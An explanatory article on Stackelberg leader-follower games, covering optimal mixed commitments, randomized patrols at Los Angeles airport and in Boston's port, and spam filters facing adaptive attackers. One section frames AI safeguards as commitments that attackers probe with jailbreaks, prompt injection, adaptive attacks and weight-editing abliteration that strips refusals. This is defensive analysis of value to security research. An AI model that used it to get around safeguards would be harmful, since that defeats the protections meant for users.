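# Stackelberg Games of Committed Defenses and Adaptive Attackers

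## What is a leader-follower game, and why is the defender the leader?

A Stackelberg game, or leader-follower game, is a model from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy. The other, the follower, sees that commitment and chooses the best response. Economists developed the model to study competing firms. Since the 2000s, security researchers have used it to study guards and attackers, with the defender as the leader. More recently, they have applied it to people who protect AI systems and people who try to get around that protection.

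Stackelberg games are named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, a German economist who described the model in a 1934 study of market structure. Two firms sell the same product. The leader sets its output, the follower sees that figure and sets its own, and the price falls as total output rises. In one textbook version with identical firms, the leader makes 2,000 units and earns 2 million, while the follower makes 1,000 units and earns 1 million. If both had to choose at the same moment, each would earn about 1.78 million. Once the follower has settled on 1,000 units, the leader would earn more by cutting its output to 1,500. But a follower who expected that cut would have produced more, so the leader benefits from moving first only because it can't change its output afterward. In the literature, "commitment" means a strategy fixed in advance that the leader cannot revise once the follower has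 responded.

### Players, payoffs and strategies

A player is a person or group that makes a choice in the game. An and Tambe, in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, count a police force or a terrorist organization as one player if its members carry out a joint strategy. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. In a zero-sum game, the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. Real security conflicts are often not quite zero-sum. An attacker may care about the cost of an attack or a target's propaganda value, and Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2011), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, note that neither need matter much to the defender.

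A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, and its payoff is the average of those actions' payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. If a mixed strategy is a best response, every action it uses with positive probability is also a best response, since otherwise the player would do better by dropping the weaker actions. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each chosen without seeing the other player's choice, from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

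### Matching pennies

Matching pennies is a minimal example of the risk a leader faces. Each player places a coin heads or tails up. The leader wins the follower's coin if the two match and loses her own if they don't. In the table, the leader's payoff comes first.

| | Follower: heads | Follower: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Leader: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

When both players choose at once, no pair of pure strategies is stable, because whoever is losing wants to turn the coin over. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player picks heads half the time and wins half the rounds.

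If the leader goes first with her coin face up, she loses every round, whichever side she picks.

Suppose instead that the leader commits to a random draw. Her coin shows heads with probability *p*, which the follower knows, but he doesn't see the result until he has chosen. He wins with probability *p* if he plays tails and 1 − *p* if he plays heads, so he picks whichever is more likely to win. If she favors heads 70% of the time, he plays tails and she loses 70% of the rounds. At *p* = 1/2, both of his options win half the time, so knowing *p* doesn't help him. Her average payoff rises from −1 to 0, even though she hides only the result of the draw.

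John von Neumann proved the general result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the first player's average payoff when she plays the mixed strategy *x* and her opponent plays the mixed strategy *y*. In every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions,

max over *x* of [ min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*) ] = min over *y* of [ max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) ].

The left side is the payoff she can secure if her opponent learns *x* and then chooses the strategy that is worst for her. On the right, he has to reveal his strategy first. In matching pennies, the two sides are −1 and +1 if the players can use only pure strategies, so the order of play matters. When both players can mix, both sides are 0 and the order no longer matters. This common number is the value of the game. The leader's best mixed commitment in a zero-sum game is therefore a strategy that she could also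 play in a Nash equilibrium, as Conitzer explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016), and making it public neither helps nor hurts her. An attacker in such a game gains nothing by learning the defender's probabilities, provided that she chose them optimally.

### A game in which leading pays

Moving first can help the leader considerably when the players' interests conflict only in part. Korzhyk and colleagues use the following game, in which the leader picks a row and the follower a column.

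| | Follower: c | Follower: d |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader: a** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader: b** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at once, the leader should play a, which gives her one more than b whether the follower plays c or d. The follower can work this out, and his best response to a is c. So the only Nash equilibrium is a with c, and the leader gets 1. She would much prefer him to play d, but he has no reason to while he expects her to play a.

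If she commits publicly and irrevocably to b, the follower does better by playing d, which gives him 1 instead of 0, and she gets 2. Whatever the follower does, b gives her less than a, yet committing to b doubles her payoff. Merely announcing b would not work because, as Conitzer points out, she would always be tempted to switch back to a for one extra unit, and a follower who expected this would play c.

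She can do even better by mixing. If she plays a with probability *p*, the follower gets *p* from c and 1 − *p* from d, so he plays d as long as *p* is at most one half. While he plays d, she earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so she wants the highest *p* that keeps him there. She gets 2.49 at *p* = 0.49 and 2.5 at *p* = 0.5, but above one half he switches to c and her payoff drops to *p*.

The figure of one half comes from the follower's payoffs. An and Tambe give a variant that adds 2 to each of the leader's payoffs and gives the follower 2 instead of 1 when he answers b with d. In this variant, the leader gets 3 in the Nash equilibrium and 4.5 from an even mix. But the follower will still choose d when the leader plays a up to two thirds of the time, and at that limit she gets about 4.67. She has to know the follower's payoffs to find the limit, while he only has to see what she has committed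 to.

### Ties

At exactly one half, the follower in the first version of the game is indifferent between c and d. The leader gets 2.5 if he chooses d but only 0.5 if he chooses c. Researchers resolve this by assuming that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. Under that assumption, the leader's best commitment and the follower's best response to it form a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

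The rule that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor has a technical purpose, though it sounds generous, especially when the follower is an attacker. Without it, the leader would have no best commitment, because she could always do slightly better by moving from 0.49 to 0.499, then to 0.4999, and so on. She usually loses little without the rule because, as Korzhyk and colleagues observe, she can generally shift her probabilities a little so that the follower strictly prefers the action she wants.

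### Can commitment backfire?

A leader who commits to her best mixed strategy does at least as well as she would in simultaneous play. If she commits to her strategy from any Nash equilibrium, every action the follower was using is still a best response. Under the tie rule, he picks the best response that suits her most, so she gets at least her Nash payoff, and her best commitment may give her more. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, analyzed these games completely, including those where ties matter. Without the tie rule, the leader may end up anywhere in a range of payoffs, but they showed that this range compares favorably with the range of her Nash payoffs.

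The argument works because the leader can commit to her own Nash strategy. If that strategy is mixed and she can commit only to pure actions, the guarantee no longer holds. In matching pennies, for example, her best pure commitment gives her −1, while the equilibrium gives her 0. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* uses the example of rock-paper-scissors, where committing to rock is plainly a bad idea but committing to play each action with probability one third does no harm. Pure commitment can still help, as the commitment to b benefited the leader. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, state that the best pure commitment may or may not beat a Nash equilibrium, depending on the game.

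The von Stengel and Zamir result compares leading with choosing at the same time as the other player, so it does not imply that leading is better than following. In matching pennies, following is far better when the follower can see the leader's coin.

### Seeing the odds and seeing the draw

The arguments for mixed commitments hold only if the follower cannot see the outcome of the draw before he acts, though he may know the probabilities.

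In the same two-by-two game, suppose the leader tosses a fair coin to choose between a and b. If the follower knows only that the coin is fair, he plays d and she averages 2.5. If he sees how it landed, he answers a with c and b with d, so she gets 1 half the time and 2 the other half. Her average falls to 1.5, and she would have done better by committing to b outright, which gives her 2. Conitzer concludes that a leader whose draw will be visible never has a reason to randomize, since some definite action is always at least as good.

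Sauerberg and Oesterheld distinguish followers who see the leader's specific action from followers who see only the leader's long-run distribution over actions. Both situations are common. The patrol games that An and Tambe describe are an example of the second. If police follow one mixed strategy for months, a patient observer can learn how often a checkpoint stands on a road, but not whether it will be there tomorrow.

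This distinction is easier to miss with software. If a filter makes a new random draw for every request, the attacker can't see the draw before acting. But if a company draws the filter's settings at random only once, before release, an attacker who can test the filter freely will soon learn how that particular filter behaves, and the randomness no longer protects anyone.

### Why the defender goes first

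Von Stackelberg's leading firm moves first because doing so is profitable, whereas defenders of machine learning systems mostly move first because they have to release something. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that the defender of a system that classifies inputs would be much better off going second. An attack method that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, and a defender who sees samples from it can train a new model on them. The research they reviewed generally assumed the harder order, in which the defender builds one model that must withstand every method an attacker might then devise. When attackers tune their inputs to that model, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn from.

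The same order holds for language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its input or output. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Prompt injection is text planted in data that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose intent the attacker works against, the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or optimizes against the particular defense it faces, which makes it an attempt at a best response in the game.

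A deployed safeguard resembles a commitment because the developer has released it and anyone with access can probe it by sending inputs and observing the responses. An attacker can try a new input in seconds, while the developer needs a round of training or engineering, then testing and a rollout, to change the safeguard. Attackers can therefore try many inputs before the safeguard changes. A safeguard that treats the same input the same way each time is close to a pure commitment, which has no theoretical guarantee.

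The likeness is closest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) concerns a defense against abliteration, which alters the weights to remove a model's tendency to refuse. The defender edits the weights and releases the result, and the attacker examines it before choosing an attack. His payoff is the attack's success rate, minus its cost and a penalty if the model comes out too damaged to be useful. The defender minimizes the sum of that success rate, the cost of her edit, and a penalty for harming the model herself. Each side has its own cost and penalty, so the game isn't zero-sum. The formula also has the attacker break ties against the defender, which reverses the strong Stackelberg convention but is arguably more natural for a security problem.

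Work on computer networks uses the same order of moves. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender chooses which machines to protect, and an intruder who knows that choice picks the route most likely to reach a target undetected.

In the Stackelberg account, the defender's move is the whole rule that assigns a distribution of replies to each possible prompt, and the defender leads because the developer settles that rule before any prompt arrives. If the defender's move is instead a single reply, the attacker goes first, because the prompt comes before the reply. *MAGIC* (2026) uses this second model, in which the attacker selects a prompt and the defender selects a reply after seeing it. Its equilibrium requires the best possible reply to every prompt. That makes sense as a goal for training, but a deployed model that handles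 some prompt badly will keep doing so until somebody changes the model.

Attackers seldom see a defense completely. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, treat the auditing of human feedback used in training as a leader-follower game. They concede that full knowledge of the audit policy is unrealistic, but note that people can often learn parts of it, such as which annotators tend to get rechecked. They defend assuming an observant attacker as a conservative design principle, because a policy that holds up under partial leakage will probably hold up in milder conditions. This is a reason to plan for an observant attacker, but it does not prove that the resulting plan is best against an unobservant one.

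The weaker part of the analogy is "cannot revise", because developers do revise their defenses. In November 2026, OpenAI patched ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode after researchers found a way around it, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. One can treat each version as a commitment that lasts until the next update, which is reasonable if attackers get a lot done between updates. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, instead model a defender who keeps repairing the system through filters, safety training, tool permissions or changes to the surrounding application. She commits to how much she will invest in finding flaws before attackers do and in repairing them after a compromise, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. A defender who patches every week can still be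 the leader in that game, as long as she can't quietly cut the patching budget after the attacker has made his plans.

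## How is the best commitment computed, and what did its use in physical security show?

The leader in the two-by-two game could find her best commitment by raising one probability until the follower was about to switch. An airport police force with eight terminals, several access roads and a few dog teams has too many combinations for this method. To advise such a force, researchers needed a simple model of guarding and a procedure for solving it.

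### The security game

In a security game, a defender has too few resources, such as guards, dog teams or patrol boats, to protect every target. An attacker picks a target after observing how often the defender protects each one. A pure strategy for the defender is one complete assignment of resources to targets. A mixed strategy gives every target *t* a coverage probability *q*(*t*), the chance that at least one resource is protecting *t* when the attack comes.

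Each target has four payoffs. Write *Dc*(*t*) and *Du*(*t*) for what the defender gets from an attack on *t* when it is covered and uncovered, and *Ac*(*t*) and *Au*(*t*) for what the attacker gets. Korzhyk and colleagues require only that coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker, so *Dc*(*t*) is greater than *Du*(*t*), and *Au*(*t*) is greater than *Ac*(*t*). If he attacks *t*, the expected payoffs are

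defender: *q*(*t*) × *Dc*(*t*) + (1 − *q*(*t*)) × *Du*(*t*)

attacker: *q*(*t*) × *Ac*(*t*) + (1 − *q*(*t*)) × *Au*(*t*)

*Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which attacking a target earns the attacker 30 if it is unguarded and −10 if it is guarded. The defender gets −20 in the first case and 5 in the second. If the defender guards the target with 50% probability, the attacker's expected payoff from attacking is 10 and the defender's is −7.5. At 75%, the attacker's expected payoff falls to zero, and above that the attacker does better by not attacking.

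Only the attacked target matters in these formulas. If a bomb goes off in terminal 1, the loss is the same whether the dogs were in terminal 2 or terminal 3. This greatly reduces the computation, because ten guards can be spread over 100 targets in about 17 trillion ways, but the payoffs depend on just 100 coverage probabilities, one per target. When any guard can protect any single target, the defender can achieve every set of coverage probabilities that adds up to no more than the number of guards.

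### One linear program for each response

The best commitment is awkward to find because the leader's payoff jumps when the follower changes his response, as it did at one half in the earlier game. In 2006 the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method that avoids the jumps by fixing the follower's response in advance.

1. Choose one of the follower's actions, *j*.
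2. Among all the mixed strategies to which *j* is a best response, find the one that pays the leader most when he plays *j*.
3. Do the same for each of his other actions.
4. Compare the results and keep the commitment with the highest payoff.

Step 2 is a linear program, a problem in which someone maximizes a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Let *x*(*i*) be the probability of the leader's action *i*, and let *L*(*i*, *j*) and *F*(*i*, *j*) be the payoffs of leader and follower. The program is

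maximize the sum over *i* of *x*(*i*) × *L*(*i*, *j*),

subject to: the sum over *i* of *x*(*i*) × *F*(*i*, *j*) ≥ the sum over *i* of *x*(*i*) × *F*(*i*, *k*), for every other action *k*,

where the probabilities *x*(*i*) can't be negative and must add up to 1. If *j* is never a best response, no *x* satisfies the constraints and the leader ignores that program. The sign "≥" lets *j* tie with other actions, which is how the rule that ties go the leader's way enters the calculation.

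The earlier game needs two programs, one for c and one for d. In the program for c, the leader maximizes *p*, her probability of playing a, subject to *p* ≥ 1 − *p*, which gives *p* = 1 and a payoff of 1. In the program for d, she maximizes 2 + *p* subject to 1 − *p* ≥ *p*, which gives *p* = 1/2 and a payoff of 2.5. She chooses the second solution because its payoff is higher.

In a security game where each guard can protect only one target, the defender solves one optimization problem per target. The unknowns are the probabilities of covering each target. The constraints are that the attacker finds the chosen target at least as attractive as any other and that total coverage does not exceed the number of guards.

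For any two-player game written out as a payoff table, a computer can find the best mixed commitment in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The method solves one linear program for each of the follower's actions, and each program can be solved in polynomial time.

Uncertainty about the attacker makes the problem much harder. In a Bayesian game, the follower may be one of several types, each with its own payoffs, and the leader knows only how likely each type is. Because the types may respond differently, she would need a program for each combination of responses. With ten targets, that means 10 programs for one type and 100,000 for five. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that this version is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. Practical software instead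 uses a single program with yes-or-no variables for each type's choice. It can be slow in the worst case, but many real instances are manageable.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets, A and B. If unguarded, A is worth 3 to the attacker and B is worth 1. He gets nothing from a guarded target, and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Defender's strategy | Attacker gets from A | Attacker gets from B | Defender concedes |
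|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always guard B | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Fair coin | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| A 75%, B 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best fixed assignment is to guard A, which lets the attacker gain 1 from B. If the guard instead stands at A with probability *q*, the attacker expects 3(1 − *q*) from A and *q* from B. Both equal 0.75 when *q* = 0.75, and any other *q* would make one of them larger. Both linear programs return this solution.

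Placing the guard by a fair coin flip does worse than leaving the guard at A permanently. Randomness is useful only with the right weights, which aren't always obvious. With two targets, they are proportional to the targets' values, 3 to 1. With a third target worth 1, proportional coverage (60%, 20% and 20%) concedes 1.2, because the attacker still goes for A. The optimal coverage is about 71%, 14% and 14%, which concedes 0.86.

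Some targets should get no protection. If the third target were worth only 0.5, the attacker would ignore it, since he can get 0.75 elsewhere. Any time the guard spent there would make A or B more attractive.

### Checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a program called ARMOR since August 2007 to choose the times and places for vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and for patrols by bomb-sniffing dogs in the terminals. Officers enter the number of checkpoints or dog teams available. The software uses this number and payoffs based on experts' estimates to compute the best probabilities, then draws a schedule from them. The game is Bayesian, so the police can allow for both a well-financed terrorist group and an amateur.

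According to *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010), the police used to run a single checkpoint that stayed in one place all day and moved between roads in a fixed, repeating order. Anyone who had worked out the order could tell which road would be watched on a given date, so it is clear even without crime statistics that replacing the schedule was an improvement against such attackers.

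The statistics are harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues compared violations found at the checkpoints in the 15 months before ARMOR with those found in 2008. Drug-related offenses rose from 4 to 30, and firearm violations also rose. In January 2009, seven stops turned up guns, including one vehicle with 16 handguns and several rifles. But Taylor and colleagues explain that a larger security budget had paid for several checkpoints a day instead of one, and that the police now moved them around during the day. With more checkpoints, police would find more guns under almost any schedule. The records also omit the weapons that got through, so nobody can calculate what share the police caught. In addition, few people carrying drugs or guns to an airport are the terrorists that the game describes.

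Simulations allow a cleaner comparison. Jain and colleagues used ARMOR's own models of the dog patrols to calculate the defender's expected payoff under optimized schedules and under schedules that treated all terminals alike. Six dog teams sent out uniformly at random had an average payoff of −1.47, while three optimized teams averaged 1.11 and six averaged 4.41. An optimal schedule by definition does at least as well as a uniform one with the same number of teams, but here it did better with half as many. This result holds only for an attacker who has the payoffs in the model and responds perfectly to the schedule.

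Taylor and colleagues tested some of these assumptions. Multiplying the defender's losses from successful attacks by four left the schedules for one and three checkpoints unchanged and only slightly changed the schedule for two. It also made little difference whether the attacker broke ties in the defender's favor, against her, or at random. But they warn that such models can be quite sensitive to errors in the payoffs. In their own laboratory games, people played the attacker, and ARMOR's schedules again beat uniform ones.

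### Air marshals and port patrols

The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts armed officers on commercial flights, began using a similar program, IRIS, in October 2009 for some international routes. The targets are flights, and the marshals have to fly tours that bring them back to where they started. For one week of flights in a test region, officials would have had to enter 10,284 payoffs, four for each of 2,571 flights. The developers had them rate general attributes of flights instead, so they needed to make only 114 entries.

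No field results for IRIS are public. The service ran its own evaluation, told the developers that the system met its requirements, and kept the details secret. In simulations with invented payoffs, uniform random scheduling did 19% worse than the optimized schedule in the largest region tested.

The Coast Guard's program, PROTECT, came into use in the port of Boston in April 2011, and its evaluation includes the most informative field data of the three. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, compared the patrols crews made before and after the program was introduced. When people made the schedules, patrols were frequent on one day of the week and sparse on another, and on some days the more valuable targets got fewer visits than the less valuable ones. Afterward, the weekly pattern disappeared and the valuable areas got steady attention. The U.S. Coast Guard gives the same account.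 These data directly measure the patrols the program was supposed to control, but not the attackers' behavior.

There is less evidence about attackers. A Coast Guard team that played the part of terrorists rated the patrols' deterrence higher after PROTECT than before. Crews had documented no illicit activity before the program and reported some afterward, with no extra boats or money. An and colleagues take this as support for the model. But the mock attackers had also helped improve the guidance on how crews should conduct a patrol, so the schedule can't account for all of the improvement, and the increase in reported activity may partly reflect a change in what crews wrote down.

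### Counting attacks that never happened

None of these evaluations shows that the number of attacks fell. Terrorist attacks on any one airport or port are so rare that years without one prove very little. A good defense is also supposed to work partly by deterring attackers, and Taylor and colleagues point out that measuring deterrence requires knowing how many attacks would have happened otherwise.

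An experiment wouldn't easily fix this. Jain and colleagues rejected a study in which the police would switch between old and new schedules every few months. They would have had to hold everything else constant, from passenger numbers to world politics. Attackers watching a policy that kept changing might also behave differently than they would under a permanent one. Taylor and colleagues add that switching off a security measure to see what happens may be unethical.

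*How to Quantify Deterrence and Reduce Critical Infrastructure Risk* suggests calculating how far a defense lowers the attacker's expected payoff instead. The result can help in comparing plans, but it isn't an independent check because it comes from the same kind of model that produced the schedule. It's also unclear what counts as success. If a terrorist gives up on the Los Angeles airport and attacks another one, the Los Angeles police have done their job, but the country may be no safer.

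Dollar figures for the benefits of these systems are estimates as well. Course slides from Harvard (2022), citing cost-benefit papers, list savings of $30 million for ARMOR and $35 million for PROTECT. *Assessing the Benefits and Costs of Homeland Security Research (2020)* describes a method for such calculations that combines risk analysis with a full accounting of costs, from the original research to its use in the field. Unless the savings are in staff time or equipment, any such figure depends on a guess about how many attacks would have occurred and how much damage they would have done.

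The difficulty is less severe where attacks are common. Taylor and colleagues contrast airport security with fraud detection, where companies see many attempts, can often find out later which ones they missed, and can try several defenses on live data. Similarly, An and Tambe note that poachers strike repeatedly, which gives rangers enough records to learn from and adjust their patrols.

### What if nobody is watching the patrols?

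In all three systems, the developers assumed that the attacker knows the coverage probabilities. But some attackers won't bother to learn them, and undercover officers are hard to observe. An attacker who doesn't know the probabilities is in effect choosing at the same time as the defender, and in the two-by-two game the defender's best strategy was completely different when both players chose at once. A defender who can't tell whether the attacker knows the probabilities therefore seems to need two plans.

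Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in many security games the defender can use the same plan whether or not the attacker observes it. If the attacker can strike only one target, and any resource that can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of that group, then the defender's strategy in any strong Stackelberg equilibrium is also part of some Nash equilibrium. She also can't pick the wrong Nash equilibrium, because her strategy from one is still in equilibrium when paired with the attacker's strategy from another. The airport checkpoints meet the condition on resources, since each covers a single road. If the guards are identical and each can cover any one target, the defender has only one best strategy, barring coincidences in the payoffs.

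The proof compares each solution with the minimax strategy, which holds the attacker's best available payoff as low as possible. For Nash equilibrium, rescaling the probabilities with which the attacker chooses each target turns the problem into a zero-sum game, and the minimax theorem then gives the result. For the Stackelberg solution, suppose the defender's best commitment left the attacker with more than the minimum. She could then increase coverage on all of his favorite targets, by just enough to keep them equally attractive, without making any other target more tempting. He would choose from the same targets as before and she would do better at every one of them, so the original commitment could not have been her best.

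This argument may require the defender to reduce protection at one target while keeping it at another, which air marshals can't do because they have to fly the whole tour. In principle, a marshal could travel as an ordinary passenger on one leg, but that would reduce protection there only if he committed to doing nothing during a hijacking and the hijackers believed it.

Korzhyk and colleagues give an example of how much this can matter. One guard must cover either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. The attacker has no interest in 3 and 4, and the defender would much rather he attacked 1 than 2. If she always guards the first pair, he attacks target 2, the more attractive of the two, and she gets −2. If she visibly spends half her time guarding 3 and 4, target 1 becomes just attractive enough for him to attack it instead, and she gets 9.5. Guarding 3 and 4 helps her only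 if he sees her do it. Such cases seem to be rare, however. In batches of 1,000 randomly generated games with one attack and grouped targets, the Stackelberg strategy was also a Nash strategy in more than 94% of games, and the exceptions disappeared as the defender got more schedules to choose from.

When the attacker can hit several targets at once, the result fails much more often, even if each guard covers a single target. The following game, from the same paper, has one guard and an attacker who strikes two different targets. Each cell gives the payoff if the target is covered, then the payoff if it is uncovered.

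| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Defender** | −10, −11 | 0, −3 | 0, −3 |
| **Attacker** | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

An attack on target 1 badly hurts the defender even if the guard is there, since guarding it reduces her loss by only one unit. If the attacker is watching, she should still put the guard there two thirds of the time and split the remaining third between targets 2 and 3. All three targets are then equally attractive to the attacker, who breaks the tie in her favor by attacking 2 and 3, and she loses 5 in total.

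If the attacker isn't watching, guarding target 1 can't influence his choice. At least half the time, one of his two attacks will land on target 2 or 3, where the guard saves three units. So in the only Nash equilibrium, the defender leaves target 1 open, he attacks it every time, and she loses 12.5. Guarding target 1 is worthwhile only as a deterrent, which requires the attacker to see it. In the random games, conflicts of this kind were common once the attacker had two or three attacks. Korzhyk and colleagues left open what a defender should do if she faces several attacks and doesn't know whether anyone has been watching.

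### Why random patrols work

In the example with one guard and two targets, randomizing helps only if the attacker can't see where the guard is that day before attacking. If he can, he attacks B on the 75% of days when the guard is at A, and A on the other days. He then averages 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5, which is twice what he gets without looking and more than he would get if the guard never left A.

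Terrorists usually can't use that kind of last-minute information. An and Tambe describe them as careful planners who commit to a plan and don't move from target to target looking for an opening. In principle, newspaper and television coverage of ARMOR did no harm, because the schedule was designed for an attacker who already knew its probabilities.

Randomizing also makes sense only because guards are scarce. With a second guard, the defender in the example would always cover both targets and lose nothing.

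The outcome also depends on what happens to an attacker who fails. At 75% coverage, an attack on A succeeds one time in four, so an attacker who was merely turned away could come back every day and would get through on the fourth attempt on average. In the airport and port models, a single attack ends the game, which is reasonable when the police arrest or kill a terrorist who runs into them. The penalty for getting caught also determines how much coverage is needed to deter an attack. Jain and colleagues describe a target worth 30 to the attacker if unguarded and −10 if guarded, which needs 75% coverage before he no longer expects to gain by attacking it. If the penalty were 90 instead of 10, 25% would be enough. With no penalty, he would expect to gain at any coverage below 100%.

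## How does the game describe a classifier and the people who try to fool it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as a spam filter. In the game, the leader is the developer, who commits to the whole sorting rule to protect users. The follower is the attacker, who responds by editing his input until the rule puts it in the class he wants.

### Where to put the threshold

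Suppose a filter gives every message a score and flags those that score 5 or more. Of 1,000 harmless messages, 40 score 3, 20 score 4 and the rest score below 3. Of 100 harmful messages, 30 score 5, 30 score 6 and 40 score 7 or more. If nobody edits their messages, the filter makes no mistakes.

Now suppose attackers can reword a harmful message to lower its score by up to 2. Messages that scored 5 or 6 can then fall below the threshold. One that scored 7 can only drop to 5, so the filter still catches it. The developer can anticipate this rewording and lower the threshold in advance.

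| Filter flags | Harmful messages that get through | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 60 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 30 | 20 |
| 3 or more | 0 | 60 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, the best threshold is 4, with 50 mistakes instead of 60. If missing a harmful message is twice as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should lower the threshold to 3. If blocking a harmless message is twice as bad, she should stay at 5 and accept the attacks. A threshold of 5 makes no mistakes on past mail, so a developer who looked only at that mail would see no reason to lower it.

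### Four versions of the game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studies spammers who disguise their mail. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) also studies spam, and explicitly treats the filter's developer as the leader. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) considers people who adjust their own records to get a favorable decision. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes training image classifiers to withstand small changes to the pixels.

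| | Leader | What the follower may change | What a change costs him | Zero-sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Nobody, strictly: the spammer answers a standard filter, which then adapts to him | Words in a spam message | A set price per change | No |
| Brückner and Scheffer | The filter's developer | Features of any email | Half the squared distance moved, times a price | No, except in effect in a worst-case variant |
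| Hardt and colleagues | Whoever publishes the decision rule | His own attributes | Any cost function that the leader knows | No |
| Mądry and colleagues | Whoever trains the model | Pixels, up to a limit | Nothing within the limit; he can't go beyond it | Yes |

### Spam in disguise

Dalvi and colleagues started from a naive Bayes filter, which adds up evidence word by word. In their simplest scenario, the spammer gains 20 for each spam message delivered and loses 1 for each innocent-looking word he adds, so he can add up to 20 words without a net loss. He looks for the fewest words that will get the message through and gives up if he would need more than 20.

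For each incoming message, the adapted filter adds up the probabilities of all the original spam messages whose easiest disguise would produce exactly that message. If the total is high enough, the filter treats the message as spam.

On 2,412 legitimate and 481 spam emails, the standard filter missed 94 spam emails before any tampering and all 481 after the spammer added words. The adapted filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate emails. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the standard filter missed 408 spam emails and the adapted filter missed 164.

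These results favor the defender because she moves last. The spammer chose his disguises to beat the standard filter and couldn't respond to the adapted one, so the experiment doesn't measure how well the adapted filter would do as a commitment. The game isn't zero-sum, although Hardt and colleagues later grouped this work with zero-sum games. The filter's owner loses between 10 and 1,000 when she blocks a legitimate email, while the spammer gains nothing from it.

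### The bilevel problem

A true leader has to judge each possible filter by the attacks it would provoke. In slightly simplified notation, Brückner and Scheffer's problem is

minimize over *w*: *L*(*w*, *D*\*),

where *D*\* is the *D*′ that minimizes *F*(*w*, *D*′).

- *w* is the list of the filter's parameters, such as the weight it gives to each word.
- *D*′ is a rewritten version of *D*, the collection of past emails used for training. *D*\* is the version that suits the senders best once they know *w*.
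- *L* is the developer's cost. It penalizes wrong decisions on the rewritten emails, and also large weights, which tend to make a filter fit its training data too closely.
- *F* is the senders' cost. For each email it adds a penalty that rises with the filter's spam score to a rewriting cost of (*ρ*/2) × (distance between the old and new versions)², where *ρ* is the price of rewriting.

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem because one optimization problem contains another. If several rewritten versions suit the senders equally well, Brückner and Scheffer assume the senders choose the one that is worst for her, which is the opposite of the strong Stackelberg convention. In the cases they solve with their main theorem, the squared distance leaves the senders only one best choice of features, so ties don't matter.

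In the simplest case, the spam score is the weighted sum *w*·*x* of an email's features *x*, and the senders' penalty is the score itself. A sender then minimizes *w*·*x*′ + (*ρ*/2)‖*x*′ − *x*‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives *x*′ = *x* − *w*/*ρ*, which lowers every email's score by the same amount, ‖*w*‖²/*ρ*, much as in the threshold example. The developer compensates by requiring a wider safety margin on the spam side. The score drops more when rewriting is easy (small *ρ*) and when the filter puts large weights on a few words.

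Bilevel problems are hard to solve in general, and they are NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear. Brückner and Scheffer avoid the worst difficulties by letting senders change an email's features to any values, subject to a penalty. Standard software can then find a solution that is at least locally optimal.

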